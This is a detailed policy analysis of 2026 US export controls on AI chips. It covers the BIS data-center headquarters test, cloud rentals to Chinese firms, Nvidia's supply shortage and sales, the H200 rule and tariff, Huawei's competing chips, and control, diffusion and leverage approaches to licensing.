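The 90 days apply only to existing services to Chinese and other restricted customers. They do not cover new contracts, as Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões* (2026) points out. The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026) wrongly describes the period as time for non-American operators in Malaysia to get a license for their servers. New deliveries to those operators have needed a license since November 19.

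### More than half of a data center

In the same rule, BIS says that the 2023 headquarters test has always covered chips for a data center where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the total computing power. A small rental can therefore need a license even though it is far below 12 million TPP:

| Size of data center | Rented to one Chinese company | TPP rented | License? |
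|---|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s | 300 (60%) | 4.7 million | Yes, on BIS's reading of the 2023 test |
| 100,000 H100s | 5,000 (5%) | 79 million | Yes, under section 744.24 |
| 100,000 H100s | 500 (0.5%) | 7.9 million | No |

BIS says companies that broke the older requirement should report themselves. This asks a lot of companies that had followed its advice on cloud computing. It is also hard to reconcile with the fact that BIS was still considering how to deal with rentals in October 2023. If the Commerce Department did approve Datasection's plans, it approved them for a site in Osaka where Tencent was reportedly the only customer.

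Nvidia may have anticipated the 50% test. Before the November rule, it had reportedly told data centers to rent no more than 49% of their capacity to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

### How a rule about customers holds up chips

The license requirement applies to chips destined for a data center with too much Chinese business, regardless of who will use them. For example, an operator in Norway has 20,000 H100s, rents 800 of them to a Chinese company, and orders 10,000 more for European customers. The whole order needs a license because of the Chinese company, which uses 4% of the existing chips and will use none of the new ones. The operator could avoid this by reducing the Chinese company's share to 757 chips. It could also end the contract, which many operators will probably prefer to counting chips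 every month.

An operator with no Chinese customers still has to prove that it has none, and may first have to ask its customers for shareholder lists. The supplier has good reason to keep the servers in its warehouse until that proof is complete, even though waiting too long would lose it the sale, because shipping too early may break US law. In November, Nvidia took the same caution to an extreme and halted server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

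Banks have begun to make similar demands. Freedom Bunker's *Toxic Tenant* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Citi and JPMorgan have added export-control terms to a proposed $6.6 billion loan for Bridge Data Centres, which operates in Malaysia. Those terms would let the banks declare a default if they find a violation. Katten advises operators to write audit, suspension and termination rights into their customer contracts. An operator without such rights may now struggle to borrow, even if its supplier is satisfied.

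### The first cancelled contracts

Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, reportedly gave up a $150 million deal to rent B300s in Indonesia within days of BIS's announcement. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) attributes this to The Information, which had two sources. Moonshot has not publicly confirmed the deal. It had reportedly agreed to pay about half in advance, when 15% is typical, so it must have wanted the capacity badly.

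The number of chips in the lease is not public. Datasection paid about $52,000 for each of its B300s, and at that price $150 million would buy about 2,900. The lease almost certainly covered well over the limit of 223 chips. Service was to start in 2027 at the earliest, so the 90-day period would not have helped.

Other cancellations have less to do with the new rule. Oracle dropped a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after US officials raised concerns but before BIS published anything. DayOne has told its lenders that it is ending contracts for 18 megawatts with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. It began calling them the day after BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List. That listing and DayOne's hopes of going public in the United States are enough to explain the decision, although Freedom Bunker connects the 90 days DayOne has allowed for ending the contracts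 with the rule's 90-day period. ByteDance's deal with Aolani, by contrast, is in doubt largely because of the new rule.

In Johor, the property consultant Samuel Tan says capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective," according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). People in the industry told the newspaper that the effect would be uneven, since some Malaysian data centers run social media and online shopping services. Tenants that offer these services have the best chance of qualifying for the recommender exemption.

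### Controlling access instead of hardware

Controlling access is attractive because a rented chip stays with its owner. An operator can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas the US government cannot switch off a chip that has been smuggled into China. Datasection kept the right to cancel its contracts if US rules changed, and expected its chips to stand idle for about a week at worst before it found new customers. BIS could therefore license some rentals to Chinese customers on strict conditions and withdraw permission if a customer broke them.

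Cutting off access does not undo a finished training run, though. The customer can download the weights and run the model elsewhere. Cutting off access is more useful against companies that need rented chips every day to serve their users.

Privacy is one objection, because a data center may have to reveal its customers and their owners to a chip supplier, which may pass the information to the US government. Some of those customers compete with each other or with the supplier. The reply is that BIS mainly asks who the customers are, and banks already collect similar details about ownership. That answers the objection for the headquarters test, but an operator also has to know whether a customer trains models for somebody else or runs only a recommender system, which a shareholder list doesn't show.

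Suppliers also have to pay for these checks, even when none of their customers are Chinese. Few customers come near the threshold, since renting 757 H100s at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $13 million a year, and BIS expects only about a hundred extra license applications annually. But the paperwork will be a greater burden for a small operator with few lawyers than for Microsoft, and a threshold ten times higher would still have covered the largest rentals.

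Hidden ownership is a more serious problem. CNAS (2026), writing about the H200 licenses for China, called it "virtually impossible" to keep prohibited users from reaching chips through the cloud. A front company in Singapore can sign the contract without its Chinese backer appearing in any register. But the front company has to explain where it gets tens of millions of dollars and why it needs thousands of chips. Inspectors could also focus on a few places, since three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. That figure covers only the rentals researchers have found, and better-hidden ones may be elsewhere.

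In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of China's rented computing power that the rule stops delays the growth of China's frontier computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028. If half of the rented capacity escaped the rule by moving to front companies or qualifying as recommender systems, the delay would be about half as long as under full enforcement.

Enforcement also depends on people outside the United States. In June 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry said that data centers were free to choose their tenants under Malaysian law, and a Malaysian court has no obvious reason to punish an operator for ignoring BIS. BIS can, however, stop the operator's next chip delivery or put the operator on the Entity List. These are strong threats to a company that wants to expand or needs American banks. An operator with a full building, local financing and one large Chinese tenant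 has less to fear, at least until it needs to replace its chips.

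## Do limits reduce sales, or change who gets the chips?

When a supplier cannot deliver chips to a data center in Johor, another customer may buy them. Chipmakers have long warned that export limits reduce American companies' sales, but a refused order does so only if nobody else buys the chips. That depends mostly on how many customers are waiting.

### Refusing an order for 20 chips

A manufacturer sells as many chips as it can make or as many as its permitted customers want, whichever is fewer. Suppose it can make 100 chips and the government refuses an order for 20:

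| Chips wanted | Sold without the refusal | Sold after the refusal | Sales lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 110 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 90 | 90 | 70 | 20 |

In the first case, customers still want 120 chips after the refusal, so the manufacturer sells all 100 and only the recipients change. In the middle case, the shortage is too small to make up for the refused order, so the manufacturer loses part of that sale. In the last case, no other customers are waiting, so it loses the whole order.

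The model leaves out price. A seller with fewer bidders may have to charge less even if it sells every chip. The model also assumes that any customer can use any chip, which was not true of the chips Nvidia designed for China.

### A shortage since at least 2025

By late 2025 Nvidia was in the first situation. Nvidia, which makes chips called GPUs, reported record revenue that November, and Jensen Huang said that "cloud GPUs are sold out". The shortage continued into 2026. In Nvidia's August *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that customers' forecasts pointed to growth of 100% in the fiscal year ending in January 2028, but that Nvidia expected only about 70% because it could not get enough supply. Nvidia thought supply would remain the bottleneck at least until the end of that fiscal year.

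Nvidia raised its forecast to 75% the day after BIS announced the November 2026 rule, citing stronger demand and extra manufacturing capacity (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). Two weeks later, Nvidia CFO Colette Kress said that cloud providers that had planned to serve Chinese customers were largely finding other demand (The Business Times, *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama*). UDN's *算力有買家、AI 支出未見頂 輝達財務長談資金與供電兩道關卡* adds that Nvidia had taken the rule into account when it raised the forecast, and that customers still wanted more than it could supply.

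The bank UBS estimates that the rule could affect 5% to 10% of AI demand in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Chip Curbs Could Affect Up To 10% Of AI Demand* (2026). For every $100 of Nvidia's revenue this fiscal year, customers want to buy about $200 worth of its products next year, and it can supply $175 worth. Even if the rule removed 10% of that demand, customers would still want $180 worth, more than Nvidia could supply. UBS also expects American chipmakers to lose little revenue, because they could sell the affected chips to other buyers.

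The investment bank Jefferies is more pessimistic, forecasting that the rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But Nvidia is on course for more than $400 billion in revenue this fiscal year, so customers want over $100 billion more than it can supply. Nvidia would lose as much as Jefferies predicts only if demand were much weaker than customers say, or if the displaced chips were hard to sell to other buyers.

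Export limits could reduce sales or change who gets the chips. Customers who expect a manufacturer to ration its chips may ask for more than they need, so their forecasts probably overstate real demand. Nvidia also wants investors to believe that demand is strong. But it has lobbied against export controls for years and would have had good reason to publicize any large losses they caused.

A chip diverted by export limits also needs a data center with enough power and a buyer who can pay for it. Kress said that the data centers planned in the United States for 2027 have most of the electricity they need. Financing is a tighter constraint than power, at least for smaller cloud companies, which face higher borrowing costs and are recalculating how much they can afford to build.

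UBS therefore expects delayed projects, price changes and mergers rather than a collapse in spending. It considers the hyperscalers well protected and smaller or regional operators more exposed. Amazon alone is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs over about two years, so it could easily take the 10,000 from a lost Malaysian order. The Malaysian operator would find it much harder to replace them.

### What earlier controls did to Nvidia's sales

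In 2023, Nvidia also distinguished between its total sales and its sales to particular customers. That June, Kress expected no "immediate material impact" from new limits on chip sales to China but warned of a "permanent loss of opportunities" in the long run (CNN's *Nvidia says US curbs on AI chip sales to China*). When BIS tightened the controls that October, about $5 billion of Chinese orders were reportedly at risk. A spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that Nvidia was allocating the chips to other customers in the United States and elsewhere, and that the controls would not have a meaningful effect in the near term.

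In April 2025 the US government blocked sales of the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, and this time the company lost money. It had sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter before the block, lost another $2.5 billion of sales, and expected to lose $8 billion more in the next quarter, according to Capacity Media's *Nvidia flags China restrictions as business threat*. Few customers who could buy a faster chip had any use for an H20. Nvidia sold $650 million worth to one customer outside China, as Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Stock Is 'Clear Buying Opportunity'* reports, but that was a small part of what it had expected to earn.

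Nvidia's other data center sales grew by about $6 billion, or 17%, from that quarter to the next, which more than made up for the $4 billion fall in H20 revenue. The block still cost Nvidia money, since it could have sold the finished H20s as well. But such a loss is largely temporary, because although Nvidia cannot turn a finished H20 into a Blackwell, it can use its next batch of manufacturing capacity for chips that other customers want.

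Over a longer period, too, Nvidia lost most of its large Chinese market and still sold nearly everything it could make. China provided about 17% of its sales, according to a January 2025 report in ThePrint. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, licensed chips for China brought in $2.4 billion, or about 2% of data center revenue. Over roughly the same period, Nvidia's total quarterly revenue rose from $44.1 billion to $115.8 billion.

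ThePrint's report also quotes Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, who said the AI Diffusion Rule would significantly limit Nvidia's market because up to half its chips went to countries that would be "off-limits". The rule, which BIS never enforced, would have capped chip sales to most of those countries rather than banning them, so his forecast overstated its effect.

### The January 2026 H200 rule

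BIS built the idea of scarce supply into its January 2026 rule on H200-class chips for China. Among other things, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires an exporter that wants case-by-case review to certify that:

- the exports will not delay any existing or new order for the company's advanced chips from customers in the United States, allowing for normal lead times
- production for China will not take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users
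- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of what customers have received for use in the United States

These conditions mattered because Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, at around $27,000 each, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock (Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* (2026)). Under the 50% limit, sending its whole stock to China would have required Nvidia to ship 1.4 million H200s to American users. To fill all the orders, it would have needed 4 million American sales and at least 1.3 million new chips, which would have used foundry capacity.

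A strict reading of the first two conditions would rule out almost any new production for China during a shortage, since some American customer is always waiting. But the first condition allows for normal lead times, so an exporter could argue that a customer who waits as long as usual has not been delayed. In its summary of the second condition, BIS mentions foundry capacity but not memory, which Nvidia described in August as in extremely tight supply.

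The conditions protect only the supply of chips for use in the United States. A cloud company in Frankfurt, or an American hyperscaler buying for its own site there, might wait longer because of Chinese orders, and the exporter's certificate would still be true. But Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester expected minimal disruption for most customers outside China, because Beijing was giving priority to domestic chips and the H200 was already behind Blackwell (Network World's *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China*).

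#### The 25% charge

In December 2025, President Trump announced that the government would allow the H200 sales in exchange for a 25% payment. An August 2025 arrangement had called for a 15% levy on some sales to China. The government had not yet put that arrangement into a published rule when CNA's *Nvidia forecasts higher revenue but warns of China uncertainty* (2025) reported on it.

The 25% charge is formally an import tariff, probably because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. A laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before they go to China, so a chip made in Taiwan must first be imported, which makes it subject to the tariff. On a customs value of $27,000, the tariff is $6,750.

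Mondaq (2026) explains that the tariff applies to two narrow ranges of TPP and memory speed, one of which fits the H200. Imports for American data centers, startups, research and public agencies are exempt. The tariff is not limited to chips bound for China, so an H200 shipped to Germany through the United States could be subject to it. A supplier can avoid the tariff by shipping directly from Taiwan, but not when the buyer is in China, because BIS still presumes denial for chips exported there from abroad, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes.

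In a shortage, the charge makes Chinese customers less attractive to Nvidia. If a Chinese and a Japanese company would each pay $27,000 in total, Nvidia keeps more of the Japanese company's money. Even apart from that, Nvidia said in August that its sales of H200-generation chips were lowering its profit margin.

#### The GAIN AI Act

Congress had considered a similar priority for American buyers in the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate put into its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025. The act would have required chipmakers to give American customers the first chance to buy advanced chips before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. Nvidia opposed the act and said that the company did not deprive American customers in order to serve others. Negotiators left the proposal out of the final bill in December, but a month later BIS adopted part of the idea in the H200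 certifications. BIS can change those certifications much more easily than Congress can change a law.

#### Chips that reached neither side

In a statement published with the rule, Kessler said controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The sales remained small, at less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter before the August call and about 2% in the next quarter. In November Nvidia stopped the shipments without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

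By then about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them into mainland China (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026)). At $27,000 each, they were worth about $16 billion. Another buyer could have used them, but they sat idle. Even in a shortage, then, chips may not quickly go to another buyer, particularly if the seller has built up stock for one market and still hopes to sell there.

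### What Huawei can sell abroad

A customer who cannot get an American chip might buy a Chinese one. Nvidia and AMD predicted this in 2025, and Huang warned that controls could "drive half of the world's AI talent to rivals." The most likely rival is Huawei, which designs the Ascend series. European or Israeli designers would be less independent of US controls, because their chips would normally come from factories that fall under the foreign direct product rule.

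Huawei has sold few chips outside China. In September 2026 its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company could not make enough for Chinese customers and had no plans for a full international expansion (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). It supplies limited volumes to some countries where demand is particularly strong, but has not published which countries or how many chips. Huawei also recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing tight component supplies (The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*).

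The number of chips Huawei can make depends largely on SMIC, China's leading foundry. Huawei aimed to produce about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026, which was expected to fall short of demand (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026)). Each chip has a TPP of about 8,000, half that of an H100, so the year's production would equal the computing power of about 380,000 H100s. The licenses BIS announced for G42 and Humain on a single day in November 2025 covered nearly two-thirds as much. Huawei also makes other Ascend models, but Chinese customers want those too.

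The table converts the speeds that Tom's Hardware lists into TPP, with the earlier figures for the H200 and B300:

| Chip | Release | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 2023 | 15,800 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 3.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 8,000 | 0.5 |
| Nvidia R200 | 2026 | 140,000 | 8.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 960PR | 2027, planned | 32,000 | 2.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 970 | 2028, planned | 56,000 | 3.5 |
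| Huawei Ascend 980 | 2029, planned | 112,000 | 7.1 |

By this measure Huawei is about three years behind. Its planned 2028 chip roughly matches Nvidia's from 2025, and its 2029 chip would still be slower than the R200. In one place, Tom's Hardware makes the gap look larger by listing an H200 speed that the chip reaches only when it can skip zeros in the calculation. Huawei also connects thousands of slower chips into one large system. Such a system can be very powerful, but it uses much more electricity for the same work, which is a serious disadvantage in a country where power is expensive or scarce.

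#### Malaysia's possible purchase

In September 2026 Malaysia was considering Huawei's older Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth about $494 million, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. If it went ahead, Malaysia would be the first government known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. The number of chips was undecided or not public. Even if the whole budget went on hardware, the purchase would equal about half a percent of the data center investment Malaysia has attracted since 2021.

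The license requirement for Malaysia cannot have prompted the idea, because BIS introduced the requirement two months later. Malaysia's stated aim was greater control over national data, and a person familiar with the government's thinking called the decision purely commercial. The United States had warned in 2025 that using the 910C anywhere could violate US export rules, so buying from Huawei may not spare a buyer from dealing with BIS.

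Huawei is also competing to build an AI data center for the Egyptian government, and the Trump administration has been preparing a rival bid. Both cases show interest rather than deliveries, so they do not support the prediction that large numbers of foreign buyers would quickly switch. A few government contracts could still help Huawei out of proportion to their size if they persuade other countries that its systems work.

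### Goods that are easier to replace

By contrast, Zheng reports that in the US-China Business Council's survey, 82% of companies had pending licenses for items with comparable alternatives from suppliers outside the United States. For 64%, both Chinese and other foreign suppliers offered alternatives. Because of delays, 73% of the companies had lost sales to Chinese competitors and 55% had lost sales to other foreign competitors. The losses were at least tens of millions of dollars for 36%.

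The sample is tiny. The percentages are all consistent with 11 responses, so 82% was probably nine companies. Respondents also judged for themselves whether a rival's product was comparable, and a company that has just lost a sale may be too quick to say it was.

Even a larger survey of such a mix of industries would provide little evidence about AI chips. A Chinese factory that waits a year for an American valve or measuring instrument can often buy a German or Japanese one from a maker with stock to sell (the bottom row of the first table). But a Malaysian operator that wants 10,000 Blackwells cannot buy the equivalent from Huawei, because Huawei's chips are slower and it has too few of them.

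The survey helps explain why business groups' claims seem to conflict with Nvidia's results. Licensing delays can reduce sales for most exporters while having very little effect on the leading AI chipmaker's sales, as long as it has customers waiting.

### When the shortage ends

Nvidia expects supply to be short until at least January 2028. If production then catches up with demand, a refused order will again mean a lost sale. The change could come suddenly, because data centers and factories planned during a shortage often open after it ends.

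By then Huawei may have more to sell. SMIC aims to raise its capacity for 7- and 5-nanometer chips fivefold in two years, though it still gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC. If it succeeds, a country that cannot get a US license in 2028 might have an alternative it lacks today. Some of its companies might then write their software for Huawei's chips and have less reason to return to Nvidia when the license arrives. Huawei need not export hardware to start this. Tom's Hardware suggests that it could rent computing power over the cloud to foreign universities and researchers, so that they learn its software.

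China is the best example of a long-run loss. By May 2026 Huang put Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market at zero, and Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion that year. Xu said that China could not let others decide whether it got chips and had to move toward complete self-sufficiency (Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*). American controls strengthened that resolve, but Beijing was also holding back imports that Washington had approved. Chinese chips have not fully replaced Nvidia's. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans to run its models on at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips but still relies largely on Nvidia's for training.

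Few third countries could follow this path. China has its own foundries, a huge domestic market and a government willing to make companies use weaker chips. Malaysia or Saudi Arabia would have to depend on Chinese suppliers instead of American ones, and Beijing could restrict exports too. A government that worries about reliability might therefore prefer to buy from both, and American companies would then lose only part of that market.

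Until the summer of 2026, fear of unreliable supply did not keep such buyers away from Nvidia. Its sales for national AI projects, mostly through regional cloud companies, more than tripled in a year. Nvidia named Malaysia's YTL AI Cloud among the companies building on its chips. The next orders from Malaysian-owned operators like YTL will be the first real test of whether the new license requirement leads them to buy from other suppliers.

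## Should licenses serve strategic goals or avoid risk?

BIS could refuse an order from YTL because some of the chips might serve a Chinese company, or approve it because a Malaysian company that builds on Nvidia's chips is less likely to build on Huawei's. The better decision depends on what the United States wants its licenses to achieve, and people in and around the government disagree about that.

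### Two ways to review the same order

An official who wants to avoid risk refuses a license unless satisfied that no one could misuse the shipment. An official with a strategic goal first states the goal, then compares how well approval, refusal and approval with conditions would serve it.

BIS's formal standard is closer to avoiding risk. For the five countries it added in November, BIS decides whether a sale would be contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. An official can apply this test without considering whether the sale would benefit the United States. But BIS does not refuse a license over every doubt, since it applies a presumption of approval to countries in groups D:1 and D:4, such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, as A&O Shearman notes.

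Suppose a Thai telecommunications company orders 20,000 H200s for a data center near Bangkok. Most of its customers are Thai banks and hospitals, but a reseller that will not disclose its owner has reserved 1,000 of the chips. Officials also have reason to worry about Thailand. Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on GB300 servers there, according to a White House statement that Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cites in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*.

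A cautious official cannot rule out that the reseller is working for a Chinese developer, and refuses. An official whose goal is to keep computing power away from Chinese developers has to compare the options. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Decision | Chance that the chips serve a Chinese developer | Expected number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the order as it stands | 10% | 2,000 |
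| Approve it without the reseller and with regular inspections | 3% | 600 |
| Refuse, after which another buyer gets the chips | 1% | 200 |

Refusal still keeps the most chips from Chinese developers, but only 400 more than conditional approval does. The official has to decide whether that difference justifies turning away the Thai company, which might then buy from Huawei or give up the project. A cautious official would refuse the license without weighing this tradeoff.

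A strategic goal can also make an official stricter. Suppose the reseller withdraws and the Thai company passes every check. The cautious official would then approve the license. But an official who wants to keep frontier AI in the United States and allied countries might still refuse, because 20,000 H200s running at 40% of their rated speed could perform 10^26 operations in about five months. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of a model trained with that many operations.

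### Control, diffusion and leverage

Shortly before President Trump returned to office, the Carnegie Endowment sorted the debate into three strategies, based on dozens of interviews with companies, academics and officials: control, diffusion and leverage. It concedes that these categories are crude and that many people combine them, but they help to separate five goals that licenses could serve.

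#### Control

Some supporters of the controls mainly want to preserve the American lead over China in computing power. They point out that American and allied companies dominate the supply chain, while Chinese factories cannot make enough advanced chips to meet China's own demand. The lead may not last, but they think extending it by a few years would justify the controls.

Others want to keep frontier AI itself in the United States and a few close allies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in a 2024 memo. He expects AI to transform the balance of power within years and asks whether its infrastructure should be in the hands of "some capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship". A government could steal model weights from a data center in its country, much as Saudi agents stole information from Twitter in 2014 and 2015. It could also seize the data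 center, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

People worried about AI safety have their own reason to support this goal. A race between the United States and China already pushes developers to cut corners, and more competitors would leave all of them less time for testing.

The two goals lead to different policies for third countries. If the goal is to preserve the lead over China, Saudi Arabia can have any number of chips as long as no Chinese company uses them. If the goal is to keep frontier AI with close allies, a very large Saudi data center is a problem even if no Chinese company uses it.

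#### Diffusion

Supporters of diffusion want foreign customers to adopt American technology before anyone else's. Customers who have built their software on one cloud platform find it expensive to move, so the first supplier has an advantage. Some supporters also see a political benefit. Jacob Helberg, then Trump's pick for the State Department's top economic post, described American AI as respecting privacy and free speech, and Chinese AI as built for surveillance and censorship.

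Many of the supporters are companies that would profit, but they also cite historical examples. US controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign space industries grow. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, and the supporters think this mostly shrank the market for British manufacturers.

Much of the disagreement with the control camp is about how quickly AI will have its effects. If AI can shift the balance of power within a few years, even a short delay for China is valuable. If AI spreads over decades, as electricity did, the countries that use it most widely will gain the most, and holding back chips achieves little. Carnegie expected a striking new AI capability to strengthen the case for control.

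#### The American AI Exports Program

The government uses the American AI Exports Program, run by a different part of the Commerce Department from BIS, to spread American AI abroad. Companies in the program form consortia that offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, said that American leadership in AI depended on exports to allies.

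The program's selection test is an unusually clear example of a goal-based approach. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, a consortium has to name a target country or region, identify the foreign competition there and explain how its offer would advance US interests. Its case is stronger if American involvement could sway a buyer who is choosing between American and Chinese technology. The Commerce Department presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from the United States.

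Consortia submitted 78 applications between April and June 2026. On November 16 the department selected 33 of them, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. It also announced that groups formed for a single foreign deal could apply from November 30. These groups need to supply only the parts the deal requires. The government now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "super intelligence").

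A selected consortium gets priority in license reviews and referrals for federal financing, IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports. Selection does not come with an export contract. Priority can shorten the wait for a license, but officials still have to approve the sale. If one of the consortia wanted to equip the Thai company, it would need the same license as any other supplier. BIS introduced that requirement in the rule it filed for publication on the day the department announced the 33 consortia.

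#### Leverage

Supporters of leverage would allow chip sales to countries that give something in return. Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would ask only for measures that make AI safer. A country could agree to report AI incidents, protect model weights from theft, register advanced chips and require data centers to identify their customers. Both would mostly exempt small orders.

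Others would ask for much more. The Carnegie Endowment lists military bases, votes at the United Nations and an end to joint exercises with China among the possible demands. Its *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) suggests that India could lower trade barriers or buy American oil and gas instead of Russian. The main concessions so far are the Gulf states' investments in the United States and their partial break with Huawei.

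Washington can also use export controls as leverage over Beijing. President Trump was starting a trip to China when BIS announced the November rule, and Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, said it could give the United States a "fresh bargaining chip" (quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*). If Washington traded the rule away, Malaysian operators that had dropped their Chinese customers to comply would have lost that business for nothing.

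### How the goals conflict

Officials with different goals would treat the Thai order differently, even if they agreed about the risk:

| Goal | Likely decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over China in computing power | Refuse during the shortage, approve with conditions after it | For now a safer buyer will take the chips; later a refusal could send the company to Huawei |
| Frontier AI only in the United States and close allies | Refuse, or allow a much smaller order | The cluster could train a very large model |
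| Wide use of American technology | Approve quickly | Thai customers would build on American chips |
| Concessions from partners | Wait for the Thai government to make an offer | Thailand has little reason to offer anything once it has the chips |
| Security standards for data centers | Approve once the site passes inspection | The company has most reason to comply before delivery |

The sharpest conflict is between selling chips widely and using access to them as leverage. Broad sales help American companies win market share, but they also make chips less scarce, and a partner will not give up much for something it can easily buy. Negotiating also takes time, and a competitor can win the customer in the meantime.

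The two goals of the controls can conflict. American companies need more electricity for data centers than the United States can quickly supply, and Carnegie names Australia, Canada and Norway as allies with large amounts of electricity. If Washington kept nearly all chips at home, American companies would have to build data centers more slowly, and the US lead over China could shrink.

Strict limits on allies could also weaken the controls on China. Japan and the Netherlands help restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. If the United States cut off their supply of AI chips, they might stop cooperating, and Chinese factories could catch up sooner.

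### What makes a refusal worth something

Bargaining works only if the partner believes that it will get the chips by making a concession and will not get them otherwise. Suppose the Thai data center would be worth $600 million to the Thai government. If the license is refused, the government can invite an American cloud company to build one. It values that alternative less, at $450 million, because it prefers a Thai owner.

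| What the Thai government expects | Most it would concede |
|---|---|
| A refusal unless it makes a concession, and a license if it does | $150 million |
| A 50% chance that the United States gives in anyway | $75 million |
| The same, and only an 80% chance of a license after a concession | $45 million |

The exemption for American companies in the five new countries does the most damage to the American bargaining position, because it gives the Thai government another way to get a data center. Without that alternative, the Thai government would concede up to $600 million. The exemption is good for diffusion, but it limits American leverage mostly to countries that insist on owning their chips.

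Governments will concede even less because they have reason to doubt both that the administration will hold firm and that a concession will bring a quick license. The administration promotes exports through one office while requiring licenses through another. Microsoft complained of long waits for licenses for its partnership with G42, even after G42 had reportedly sold its Chinese holdings and removed its Huawei equipment. According to Emirati sources cited by the Carnegie Endowment, China's government pointed to the delays as proof that the United States was an unreliable partner.

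*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, questions whether chips will stay valuable enough to bargain with. Smugglers get around the controls, and developers can improve their models through better algorithms instead of more hardware. The paper's main example is DeepSeek, which released a competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals.

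But Moonshot's reported agreement to pay half of its Indonesian lease in advance suggests that Chinese developers still try hard to get advanced chips. Better algorithms make each chip more productive, which can also make chips more desirable. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power.

Chatham House's criticism of American inconsistency is more convincing. The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and allowed H200 sales to China while Congress was working on tighter controls. Chatham House calls this "the worst of both worlds" because suppliers and partner governments cannot plan around it. It advises partners not to depend on AI systems they do not control. A government that takes this advice will have more alternatives the next time the US seeks a concession.

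Singapore's reaction to the November rule shows that a restriction can quickly prompt offers of help. Its government first defended the country's standing as a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). A day later, the prime minister offered to help with American checks. It is unclear how much of this was new, because Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025, according to HeadTopics.

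### The case for choosing a goal

The best argument for a goal-based approach is that risk avoidance sets no clear limit on refusals. Almost any buyer could one day resell a chip or rent it to the wrong customer, so an official who looks for doubt will nearly always find some. Refusals also do harm that a risk review leaves out. An official who refuses a license for a hospital's data center in Bangkok is unlikely to be asked why, whereas one who approves a license will be asked about it if the chip is diverted and turns up in Shenzhen.

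Without a goal, BIS also has no way to decide when another country is worth adding to its controls. It extended them to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly because of diversion, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. In May 2025 Carnegie expected controls on Malaysia and Thailand to follow and warned that smugglers would move again, perhaps to India or Latin America. Fedasiuk already says the government might want to look into other markets.

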